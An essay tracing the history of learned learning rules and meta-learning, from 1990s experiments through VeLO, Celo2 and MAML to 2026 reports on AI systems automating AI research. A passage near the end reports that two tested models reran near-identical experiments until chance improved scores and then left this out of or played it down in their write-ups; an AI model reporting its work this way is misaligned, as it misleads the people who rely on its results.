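With *w* = 1.25, the resting values are 0.71 and −0.71. Near either value, each step multiplies a small disturbance by 1.25 × (1 − 0.71²), or about 0.62. After 20 steps, only 0.00007 of the disturbance is left, which is why noise rarely flips the bit. But the gradient shrinks by the same factors, so training gets almost no information about the early input that set the bit.

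Lowering *w* to 1.05 raises each factor to about 0.9, so 14 per cent of the gradient remains after 20 steps. But a steady opposing input of 0.01 is then enough to flip the bit, whereas the neuron with *w* = 1.25 can withstand an input of 0.07.

In the experiments, the neuron received three useful inputs followed by noise, and its final output had to have the right sign. Gradient descent could adjust the three inputs directly, which is easier than training another network to produce them, but it still rarely succeeded with long sequences.

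Yoshua Bengio, who was also working on learning rules at the time, returned to the gradient problem in 1995 with Salah El Hihi. In *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, they attributed the problem to "too many products" and added units that change more slowly, so that information could cross a long interval in fewer steps. On sequences of up to 100 steps, networks with several time scales made fewer errors than a network with one. In *On the difficulty of training recurrent neural networks* (2013), Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio were still trying to understand why gradients vanish and explode.

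### When each step is a weight update

A training run is also a long chain of steps, with the network's weights as the state. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, worked out the factors for a simple case in which the outer loop tunes only a learning rate. Each step of gradient descent contributes the factor

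$$1 - \theta \times \text{curvature}$$

where θ is the learning rate and the curvature measures how fast the slope of the error changes. If the curvature is 1, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a factor of 0.9, and a rate of 2.1 gives −1.1. A real network has a different curvature in each direction, so the gradient can vanish in some directions and explode in others during the same run.

A common way to avoid exploding gradients is to backpropagate through short windows of the run, but this favours rules that help quickly over rules that help later. Metz and colleagues tuned Adam's learning rate on a small network trained to recognise handwritten digits, starting close to the best value. With short windows, the outer loop moved the rate away from the best value and made the results worse. Windows of at least 1,000 steps worked better.

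Long windows are also a problem because small changes to a rule can have very large effects. The researchers trained a small network for only 40 steps with learning rates between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of one per cent, and got drastically different networks. When the final error jumps up and down like this, its slope at one point is a poor guide to how it changes nearby. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz and Freeman, 2021) described the same chaotic behaviour in recurrent networks and physics simulations.

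According to Brandon Amos's *Tutorial on amortized optimization* (2022), most methods backpropagate through only tens of steps because of exploding gradients and the memory required. Solving the same problems from scratch may take from 100,000 to more than a million steps.

To fix this, Metz and colleagues averaged the error over many slightly altered versions of the rule, which smooths out the jumps. The outer loop can estimate the slope of this smoothed error without backpropagating through the run. It trains one network with a small random change added to the rule's parameters and another with the same change subtracted, then moves the parameters towards the version that did better. This is a modern form of the evolution strategies of the 1960s. The researchers combined this estimate with ordinary backpropagated gradients, giving more weight to whichever was more reliable at the time.

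With this method they trained a learned optimiser, a small neural network of about 1,000 parameters that takes in the gradients from backpropagation and outputs the weight changes. On the image tasks it was built for, it trained a network faster than tuned versions of Adam and other standard optimisers, even counting its own computing time. To their knowledge, it was the first learned optimiser to match existing methods on that measure.

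Huang, Thérien and colleagues explain in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) that vanishing and exploding gradients led the field to adopt estimates of this kind. Cheaper computing made it possible to avoid the gradient problem by doing many more training runs. The Montreal group's gradients would have become unreliable over long runs, and its gradient-free methods needed more trials than anyone could run on large networks.

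However, the gradient problem didn't apply to all the early work. Chalmers used evolution, and the success-story algorithm compared rates of reward, so neither needed a gradient.

### Small tasks and a strong rival

Chalmers and the Montreal group found that their rules could carry over to new tasks, but the new tasks were much like the original ones. Nobody therefore knew whether the rules would work on large networks. The Montreal group also found that rules with seven parameters generalised better than rules with 16, which encouraged small rules that may have been too simple for large problems.

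Task generalisation has remained difficult. In *Automating AI Research*, a doctoral thesis that Schmidhuber supervised, Kirsch (2025) wrote that recent meta-learning mostly produces systems that learn very quickly on problems similar to the ones they trained on but have quite limited success on significantly different ones. People, by contrast, have designed learning algorithms that work on a wide range of problems. Kirsch developed several methods for finding more general algorithms.

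By 1990 anyone could apply backpropagation to a new problem without first searching for a rule, so a learned rule had to save more computing time than the search used. If the search took 20,000 hours and the new rule halved training time, people would have to use the rule on networks that would otherwise take 40,000 hours to train before it saved any time overall. The rule would also have to work on all those networks, so poor generalisation across tasks makes that total harder to reach.

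Backpropagation had weaknesses that a better learning rule might have avoided. By the late 1980s, researchers had found that it was hard to use on networks with many layers, as Schmidhuber noted in his 2014 survey. The LSTM solved much of this problem, one of backpropagation's main weaknesses, for recurrent networks by changing the units and keeping gradient descent. Researchers then had less reason to look for a different learning rule.

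### Designs without experiments

The most ambitious proposals had the least evidence. Schmidhuber's 1987 experiments were too small to demonstrate self-reference, and he published the 1993 network without any experiments. Other researchers had no working system to copy or improve and could not tell which parts of the design would cause trouble.

This explanation doesn't fit the success-story algorithm, which solved mazes and other tasks that several standard methods failed to solve, yet did not come into wide use either. It is also unclear how much early experiments with the self-referential network would have helped, since the trainable version from 2022 gave little evidence that self-reference itself is useful.

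### Four thousand months of computing

Google's researchers made the largest attempt to overcome these obstacles with more computing power. In *VeLO* (2022), Metz, Harrison and colleagues trained a "versatile learned optimiser" meant to work on almost any neural network without tuning.

VeLO has two levels because a network that runs once for every weight has to be very small. For each weight matrix in the network VeLO is training, an LSTM with 512 units reads summary information, such as the average size of the gradients, the current error and the fraction of training completed, and sets the weights of a tiny network with four units in each hidden layer. The tiny network then calculates the change to each weight.

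To train VeLO, the researchers generated a huge variety of tasks by combining different kinds of networks, data and settings, and altered some of them further. They used evolution strategies to avoid the gradient problem, and ran every task to the end. The training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's AI chips, or roughly 4,000 chip-months. Metz and colleagues estimated that learning an update rule takes about 100 million times as much computing as most supervised learning tasks.

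VeLO trained faster than Adam on all 83 tasks in a test, and more than four times as fast on about half, although Adam was tested with 15 learning rates on each task and VeLO was not tuned at all. The tasks were fairly small, and each took less than an hour on one chip.

VeLO did much worse on tasks unlike those it had trained on. It fell behind standard optimisers on models with more than about 500 million weights, and very few of its training tasks had involved models even a twentieth of that size. It also did worse when training lasted longer than 200,000 steps. VeLO did worse than Adam when reinforcement learning was used to teach a simulated four-legged creature to walk. With one of the two training methods, the creature learned only to stand still.

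Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*) then tested VeLO against five standard optimisers with default settings, on four larger tasks from MLCommons, an industry benchmark. VeLO must be told in advance how many steps training will take. When they gave it the number of steps that would fit in the full time allowed, it reached the training target on a chemistry task but missed it on predicting clicks on advertisements. When they gave it 75 per cent of that number, it missed the chemistry target but reached the advertising one.

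VeLO had the lowest training error on only one of the four tasks. On ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, its training error was more than twice Adam's, although it did best on photographs not used in training. Rezk and colleagues found that it was not consistently better or faster than the standard optimisers, and questioned whether it had been worth the computation used to train it. Four tasks are too few to overturn the results on the 83 smaller ones. Rezk and colleagues suggested that the smaller tasks were more like the ones VeLO was trained on, which would also fit the failures the Google team had reported.

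### The same job in a few hours

A group in Montreal, including researchers at Mila, the institute Yoshua Bengio founded, then reduced the computation needed. In *Celo2*, Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) trained a learned optimiser in 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. VeLO, an earlier learned optimiser, had used about 650,000 times as many chip-hours, though on different chips.

Celo2's training used only four tasks, all with small networks and images of 8 by 8 pixels. The outer loop updated the optimiser every 50 steps instead of at the end of each run. It kept a record of its earlier random changes so that these short windows did not bias the result.

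Their earlier optimiser, Celo, needed 24 hours in 2025. It also learned how large the steps should be at each stage of training, and it did not work on large tasks. With Celo2, the user chooses the step size. The learned part determines only the pattern of the weight changes, which the program always scales to the same overall size. The program also uses a step from Muon, a strong hand-designed optimiser, to balance the changes to a weight matrix more evenly across directions.

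Celo2 could train a language model with 1.3 billion weights, about a million times larger than the networks it had learned on. It beat AdamW and VeLO on that task and was competitive with Muon. On ImageNet it ran for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as the longest run it had learned on, and reached VeLO's final error in about half as many steps. The improvement in task generalisation came largely from limiting what the outer loop had to learn. The Montreal group of the 1990s had similarly recommended using prior knowledge to design a rule's form.

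Even this much computing would have been impractical in the 1990s. Schmidhuber estimated that a 1990s machine of the same price would have needed about 50 years to do the work that took 4.5 hours, and computing has become cheaper since his estimate.

Better training methods have also helped. Huang and colleagues pointed out that each run in the inner loop normally starts from random weights, so a learned optimiser practises the early steps far more than the late ones, where small errors have built up. Their method saves the network at the point where its error was lowest and often resumes from there. Early on, the learned optimiser also imitates a standard one, which keeps training stable.

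The process took less than seven hours on one graphics processor and raised a simple learned optimiser's score on one ImageNet test from 32.1 to 75.2 per cent, compared with 74.0 for AdamW. The optimiser's design did not change, so most of its earlier weakness had come from how people trained it. Celo2's design, trained with the new method, scored 76.4 per cent. It also beat AdamW and Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million weights, but Muon had the lowest error at 1.3 billion. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that their optimisers coped less well with changes in model size than strong hand-designed ones, and attributed this to their four tiny training tasks.

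*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) describes an optimiser that keeps averages of past gradients over several periods and decides how much of each to use. Training it took less than an hour, on four networks with fewer than 10,000 weights each. It beat Adam on unfamiliar language, image and graph tasks.

The learned optimiser's advantage was sometimes small, and Adam and the other standard methods had not been tuned for each task. On one image task the learned optimiser scored 31.7 per cent at the end of training and Adam scored 28.0, but gradient descent with momentum, a much older method, scored 31.2. On a small language model the learned optimiser's final error was 4.250, compared with 4.268 for Adam, but each step took 2.3 times as long as Adam's.

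### What cheap computing has not changed

Hand-designed learning methods have also kept improving. The Bengios had to compete with the backpropagation of the early 1990s, VeLO had to compete with Adam, and learned optimisers now also have to compete with Muon. Learned optimisers can borrow from these methods, as Celo2 does from Muon, but then part of their performance comes from human design. They also still depend on backpropagation for their gradients, whereas Chalmers and the Montreal group were looking for rules that could work without it.

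Larger budgets have not by themselves produced self-improvement in the strict sense either. Huang and colleagues used AdamW to train their learned optimiser, so improvements to the optimiser did not help improve it further. Some of VeLO's practice tasks were to train other learned optimisers, but evolution strategies updated VeLO itself, and its parameters stayed fixed once the outer loop had finished.

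## Why did the field turn away, and what brought the idea back?

While learned rules were running into these obstacles, neural networks fell out of favor. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) wrote in *Nature* that the machine-learning community had "largely forsaken" neural networks and backpropagation in the late 1990s, and that specialists in computer vision and speech recognition ignored them. Work on better ways for networks to learn therefore had a much smaller audience.

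These three led the later revival, so they had reason to remember the low point vividly, but a paper from the period supports their account. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt of Microsoft wrote in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003) that neural networks had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. They recalled that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had found that submissions with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted, and those on support vector machines more likely. The correlation doesn't prove that reviewers were prejudiced, because many of the best researchers may already have moved to the newer methods.

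### The rival method

Vladimir Vapnik and colleagues at Bell Labs developed the support vector machine in the first half of the 1990s. It separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. If one class has a point at 1 and the other a point at 3, any boundary between those points would separate them, and the machine picks 2. When no straight boundary separates the classes, a function called a kernel in effect adds dimensions in which a flat boundary works.

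Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, meaning the error surface is shaped like a single bowl and the same data always lead to the same solution. A neural network, by contrast, can end up with different weights each time it trains. The new method also came with a theory of how well it should do on new examples, based on the same work by Vapnik that the Montreal group had used to estimate how many tasks a learning rule needs. In 1995 Vapnik bet Larry Jackel, the head of the department, a dinner that by 2005 nobody in their right mind would still be using neural networks like those of 1995. Yann LeCun, who also worked there, signed as a witness.

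Many researchers believed that gradient descent would leave a network stuck in a poor local minimum. According to LeCun and colleagues, this is rarely a problem in large networks, which reach solutions of similar quality from almost any starting weights. In *Springtime for AI*, a 2016 Scientific American article, Yoshua Bengio wrote that researchers had dispelled the "myth" only in the previous year. The worry was more justified for self-improving networks. Schmidhuber expected many local minima in his 1993 self-referential network, and training runs of the 2022 version did get stuck.

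Research on recurrent networks also slowed in the late 1990s and early 2000s. Bengio linked the slowdown to his own theoretical work, which suggested that such networks would have trouble retrieving information from far back in a sequence. Most of the early designs for networks that learn through their activity were recurrent, so his theorem, though correct, helped to discourage work on them.

Neural networks were still out of favor in the 2000s. Bengio recalled that in the middle of the decade it was hard to publish work on them and even to persuade graduate students to work on them. The journalist Timothy B. Lee took a Princeton course in artificial intelligence in 2008. He wrote in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* that the lecture and the textbook gave him the impression that neural networks were a "backwater".

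Schmidhuber (2022) argued in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* that a history of AI written in the early 2000s would have emphasised support vector machines, probability theory, decision trees and evolutionary computation, which were behind many of the successful applications of the time. On this account, researchers moved to the methods that were working. Because these included evolutionary computation, Chalmers's search method stayed respectable even as the neural networks he had applied it to fell out of favour.

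### What "learning to learn" came to mean

The phrase "learning to learn" was popular in these years, but with a different meaning. In December 1995, a workshop after the NIPS conference was titled "Learning to Learn: Knowledge Consolidation and Transfer in Inductive Systems". Sebastian Thrun, Jonathan Baxter and Rich Caruana were among the organisers. Thrun and Lorien Pratt then edited the book *Learning to Learn* (1998), much of which was about using what a system had learned on one task to help with another.

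Caruana's multitask learning is typical. He trained a network to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk and, as extra outputs, the results of later hospital tests. Those results were not available when a doctor had to decide whether to admit a patient, so they could not be inputs. Predicting them forced the shared hidden units to learn features that also improved the risk prediction. The network learned more from its data, but still by ordinary backpropagation.

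Thrun's definition, which requires performance on a family of tasks to improve with the number of tasks seen, easily covers this case. Hospedales and colleagues point out that it also covers feature selection and combinations of several models, which few people now call meta-learning. The original meaning survived within the broader one. The 1998 book has a chapter by Schmidhuber, Jieyu Zhao and Nicol Schraudolph on self-modifying policies, and the 1997 paper on the success-story algorithm appeared in a special issue of the journal *Machine Learning* devoted to transfer.

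Other researchers used "meta-learning" to mean choosing among existing algorithms. They described each of many datasets by a few numbers, such as the number of examples and the share of missing values, and recorded which algorithm did best on it. A second program then learned to recommend an algorithm for a new dataset. It might suggest a decision tree for 300 hospital records with many gaps because decision trees had done well on similar tables. A European project called METAL worked on this around 2000. The approach suits a field in which no algorithm is best at everything, but it doesn't improve the algorithms themselves. Hospedales and colleagues find this approach hard to distinguish from automated machine learning in general.

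The original question remained open among researchers who evolved neural networks. In *Evolving Artificial Neural Networks* (1999), a long review in the *Proceedings of the IEEE*, Xin Yao divided the subject into evolving weights, wiring and learning rules. He thought a network should be able to adapt its learning rule, because the best rule depends on the wiring and the task, and he described evolving a rule as a kind of learning to learn. But nine years after Chalmers's experiment, he judged that work on evolving learning rules was still in its early stages, and most of the studies he discussed dated from the early 1990s.

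### Where the researchers went

Chalmers moved to the philosophy of mind and published *The Conscious Mind* in 1996. Samy Bengio later worked on speech and speaker recognition in Switzerland before joining Google in 2007. Yoshua Bengio stayed with neural networks but turned to other problems. In 2000, he and two colleagues presented a network that predicts the next word of a text. Schmidhuber, who had moved to the IDSIA institute in Lugano, worked on the LSTM and later the Gödel machine.

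Chalmers ran his experiment in 1990, Schmidhuber published the self-referential network in 1993, and the last clearly new result from the Montreal group came in 1994, when neural networks were still popular. Falling interest in the late 1990s therefore can't have ended those projects. It could help explain why few others took them up, and it coincides better with the end of the main experiments on the success-story algorithm in 1997 and 1998.

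A few researchers continued the work. Between 1999 and 2003, Younger, Conwell and Cotter built fixed-weight networks that learn, and Younger and Conwell worked with Hochreiter to train LSTMs to do the same. The Ford group extended its results on control, Blynel and Floreano evolved robots that learned without changing weights, and Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine. Baxter published his theory of learning from many tasks in 2000.

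Much of this work appeared at specialist conferences on neural networks and robotics. The LSTM result of 2001, in hindsight the most important, went to the International Conference on Artificial Neural Networks in Vienna, where few advocates of support vector machines would have seen it. The groups kept working, but separately and with different vocabularies, and nobody built a large research programme on their results.

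### What had changed by 2016

Around 2006 a group led by Geoffrey Hinton and convened by the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research found a way to train deeper networks. They first trained each layer on unlabelled data to reconstruct the activity of the layer below, then adjusted the whole network by backpropagation. According to LeCun and colleagues, the first major application was speech recognition, where graphics processors made training 10 or 20 times faster. The method set a record on a standard speech test in 2009, and by 2012 Android phones were using systems developed from it.

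The layer-by-layer stage had restored confidence in deep networks, but researchers later found that it was needed only for small data sets. Deep networks still needed faster hardware and larger labelled data sets.

The date the decline ended is as disputed as its causes. LeCun and colleagues dated the return of convolutional networks, a type suited to images, to their victory in the 2012 ImageNet competition. Schmidhuber called this misleading in his *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*. In 2011, a network from his group had won a traffic-sign recognition contest with half as many errors as people made and a third as many as the next-best artificial entry, which LeCun had co-written. The two sides disagree about credit and a year or so, but both date the recovery well before the return of meta-learning.

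Once training neural networks became common, researchers had a reason to care about learning rules. They had designed a series of new formulas for turning gradients into weight changes, including Adam in 2014, and each had constants to set. Deep learning had also replaced features that people designed with features that networks learned. Hospedales and colleagues describe meta-learning as the next step, in which the learning algorithm is learned too.

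Software had removed much of the labour. In 1990 the Montreal group had to work out by hand how a parameter of the rule affects the final error, and they needed new algebra and new code for each new form of rule. Later programs record every arithmetic operation and apply the chain rule to the record automatically. Because a step of gradient descent is arithmetic, they can differentiate through training as well. The Bengio brothers both contributed to these tools. Yoshua's laboratory developed Theano, and Samy and two others wrote the first version of Torch, the ancestor of PyTorch, which most researchers now use.

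Finally, researchers had enough tasks, whereas Chalmers had prepared only 30. The Omniglot collection contains 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Learning to tell any five characters apart counts as a task, so 1,200 characters provide about 20 trillion tasks. These tasks overlap heavily and are much alike, but an outer loop needs only a small fraction of them, and it can always test on characters it has never used.

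### A network that trains networks

In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent* (2016), Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, replaced the formula for weight changes with an LSTM. The LSTM receives the gradient for one weight and outputs the change to that weight. It has two layers of 20 units. The same LSTM is used for every weight in the network being trained, but it keeps a separate memory for each. The Montreal group had insisted on the same kind of sharing, for much the same reasons.

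The LSTM's memory lets the learned rule adjust its steps to a weight's past gradients, as Jacobs's hand-written rule did in 1987. The outer loop found the learned rule by gradient descent on the errors summed over 100 steps of training. To save computation, the researchers backpropagated through 20 steps at a time and ignored how changing the LSTM alters the later gradients it receives.

On a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the learned optimiser reduced the error faster than Adam and other standard methods, each with its learning rate tuned. It still worked when the network had twice as many hidden units or a second hidden layer. It failed when the researchers replaced the sigmoid activation function with ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged. This changed only one line of the network's definition, and any standard optimiser could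 handle the new problem. Most practical networks used ReLU. The result still attracted attention because a learned rule had beaten the rules that everybody was using, in a setting that others could copy and extend.

### Learning where to start

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017), usually called MAML, took a simpler approach. It keeps ordinary gradient descent as the inner loop and learns only the starting weights, $w_0$. For each task *i*, the network takes a step of size α from the same start:

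$$w_i = w_0 - \alpha \nabla L_i(w_0)$$

The outer loop then adjusts $w_0$ to reduce the sum of the errors $L_i(w_i)$, each measured after the step on different examples from the same task.

A network with one weight shows why this differs from training on all the tasks at once. In task A the input is 1 and the target is 0, so the ideal weight is 0. In task B the input and target are both 3, so the ideal weight is 1. The learning rate is 0.1, and the error is half the squared difference between the output and the target. One training step covers a tenth of the distance to the ideal weight on task A and nine tenths on task B, because the larger input produces a larger gradient.

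| Starting weight | After a step on A | After a step on B | Sum of the two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

Ordinary training on both tasks ends at 0.9, which gives the lowest total error if no further learning follows. MAML ends at 0.1, a starting point close to the solution of task A, because the network learns task A slowly but can reach the solution of task B in a single step.

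On Mini-ImageNet, with one labelled photograph from each of five unfamiliar categories, MAML classified 48.7 per cent of new images correctly. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 43.6 per cent. With five photographs from each category, MAML scored 63.1 per cent. Simulated robots trained with the same method learned to run in a given direction after one or a few updates. The exact calculation requires second derivatives because the outer loop differentiates a step that already contains a gradient. A version that left them out needed less computation and scored nearly the same on the photographs, with 48.1 and 63.2 per cent.

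"Model-agnostic" means that MAML works with any model that learns by gradient descent, which made it easy to adopt. But it is far less ambitious than the work of the early 1990s, because the designer chooses both the inner and outer learning rules and the system learns only its initial parameters.

Samy Bengio returned to the subject in *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?* (2019), where he and three colleagues tested how much of this was really fast learning. When they let only the last layer of a MAML network change during the inner loop, accuracy hardly fell. Most of the benefit therefore came from features that the network had already learned and reused on new tasks. That is close to what the 1995 workshop had meant by learning to learn.

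### Inherited or rediscovered?

Some later papers explicitly credit the early work. Andrychowicz and colleagues wrote that their approach built on the 2001 papers by Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, changing the design so that it could train larger networks. Their co-author Tom Schaul had written his doctorate under Schmidhuber, and the two had published an encyclopaedia article on meta-learning in 2010. The MAML paper cites the Bengios' 1990 report and Schmidhuber's 1992 work as early examples of learning how to update a network, but proposes a different approach.

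In other cases, researchers noticed the connection only afterwards. GPT-3's developers remarked that learning from examples in a prompt resembled the 2001 experiment, but they had not set out to repeat it. Schmidhuber's 1991 fast weights had no visible influence on the 2017 transformer. In 2021, his group reported that a simplified transformer does the same arithmetic as fast weights.

Researchers most readily revived the part of the early work closest to ordinary practice, an outer loop that uses backpropagation to tune a fixed inner learner. Google's attempts to evolve update rules followed in 2018 and 2020. Self-reference returned last, in a 2022 version from Schmidhuber's own group.

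### AI systems as researchers

By 2026 the large laboratories were pursuing the original aim by having language models propose training methods, write the code and run the experiments, rather than by tuning a formula. Epoch AI, a research group, tested whether models could do this unaided (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method as good as SDPO, a recent technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen SDPO, and each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

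Like Chalmers's test, this one used a known human-designed rule as the standard for success. But Chalmers's search space contained the delta rule from the start, while these models could write any program.

Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training. At equal training times it achieved 15 per cent, and it seemed to copy techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and both acknowledged in their working notes that this would inflate the results. In the write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and Sol left them out. A self-improving system that reported its progress this way would keep useless changes. The success-story algorithm had the same weakness, but the problem is worse here because the system itself produces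 the misleading evidence.

Newer models whose training data probably included the SDPO paper did better, but still did not match its results. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye concluded that implementing ideas is a bottleneck, as well as coming up with them.

This test covered one method and a handful of models, and its standard was severe. SDPO is a published success, and most human projects with the same budget would also fail to match it. In a second test, described in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars' worth of resources and six days. The original papers' human authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had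 proposed some impressive directions, but they dropped them after weak tests on poor or synthetic data and left more than half of their model-use budget unspent. The reviewers knew that machines had written the papers, which may have counted against them.

The models contribute far more when they work alongside people. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that its research organisation was using 3.1 working days of agent time for every working day of human labour. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model time a day at public prices. The company believes it now has an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, and it aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

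According to the same account, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the priorities and judged which results to pursue. Researchers ran more experiments than ever, but the company's computing power had also grown, so the increase wasn't all due to the agents. The models alone don't meet the strict standard for self-improvement, but the company and its models together do, because each better model is a better assistant in building the next.

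People disagree about how much this speeds up progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. It also found that AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a margin of error of 1.5 to 2.8 times and reports that staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

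Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objected that a company whose researchers get faster will also buy them more computing power for experiments. He used a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research computing to the power 0.45. Doubling the rate of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if computing stays fixed, but only twice as much if computing doubles too. Counting the extra computing brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

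The formula also casts doubt on the staff's estimates. It implies that twelve times the labour, with no extra computing, would make software progress almost four times as fast, about double the measured acceleration. Either people overrate the help they get, or the best model arrived too recently to have much effect on a year's average. Outsiders have little way to tell which, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), on the grounds that it could help competitors.
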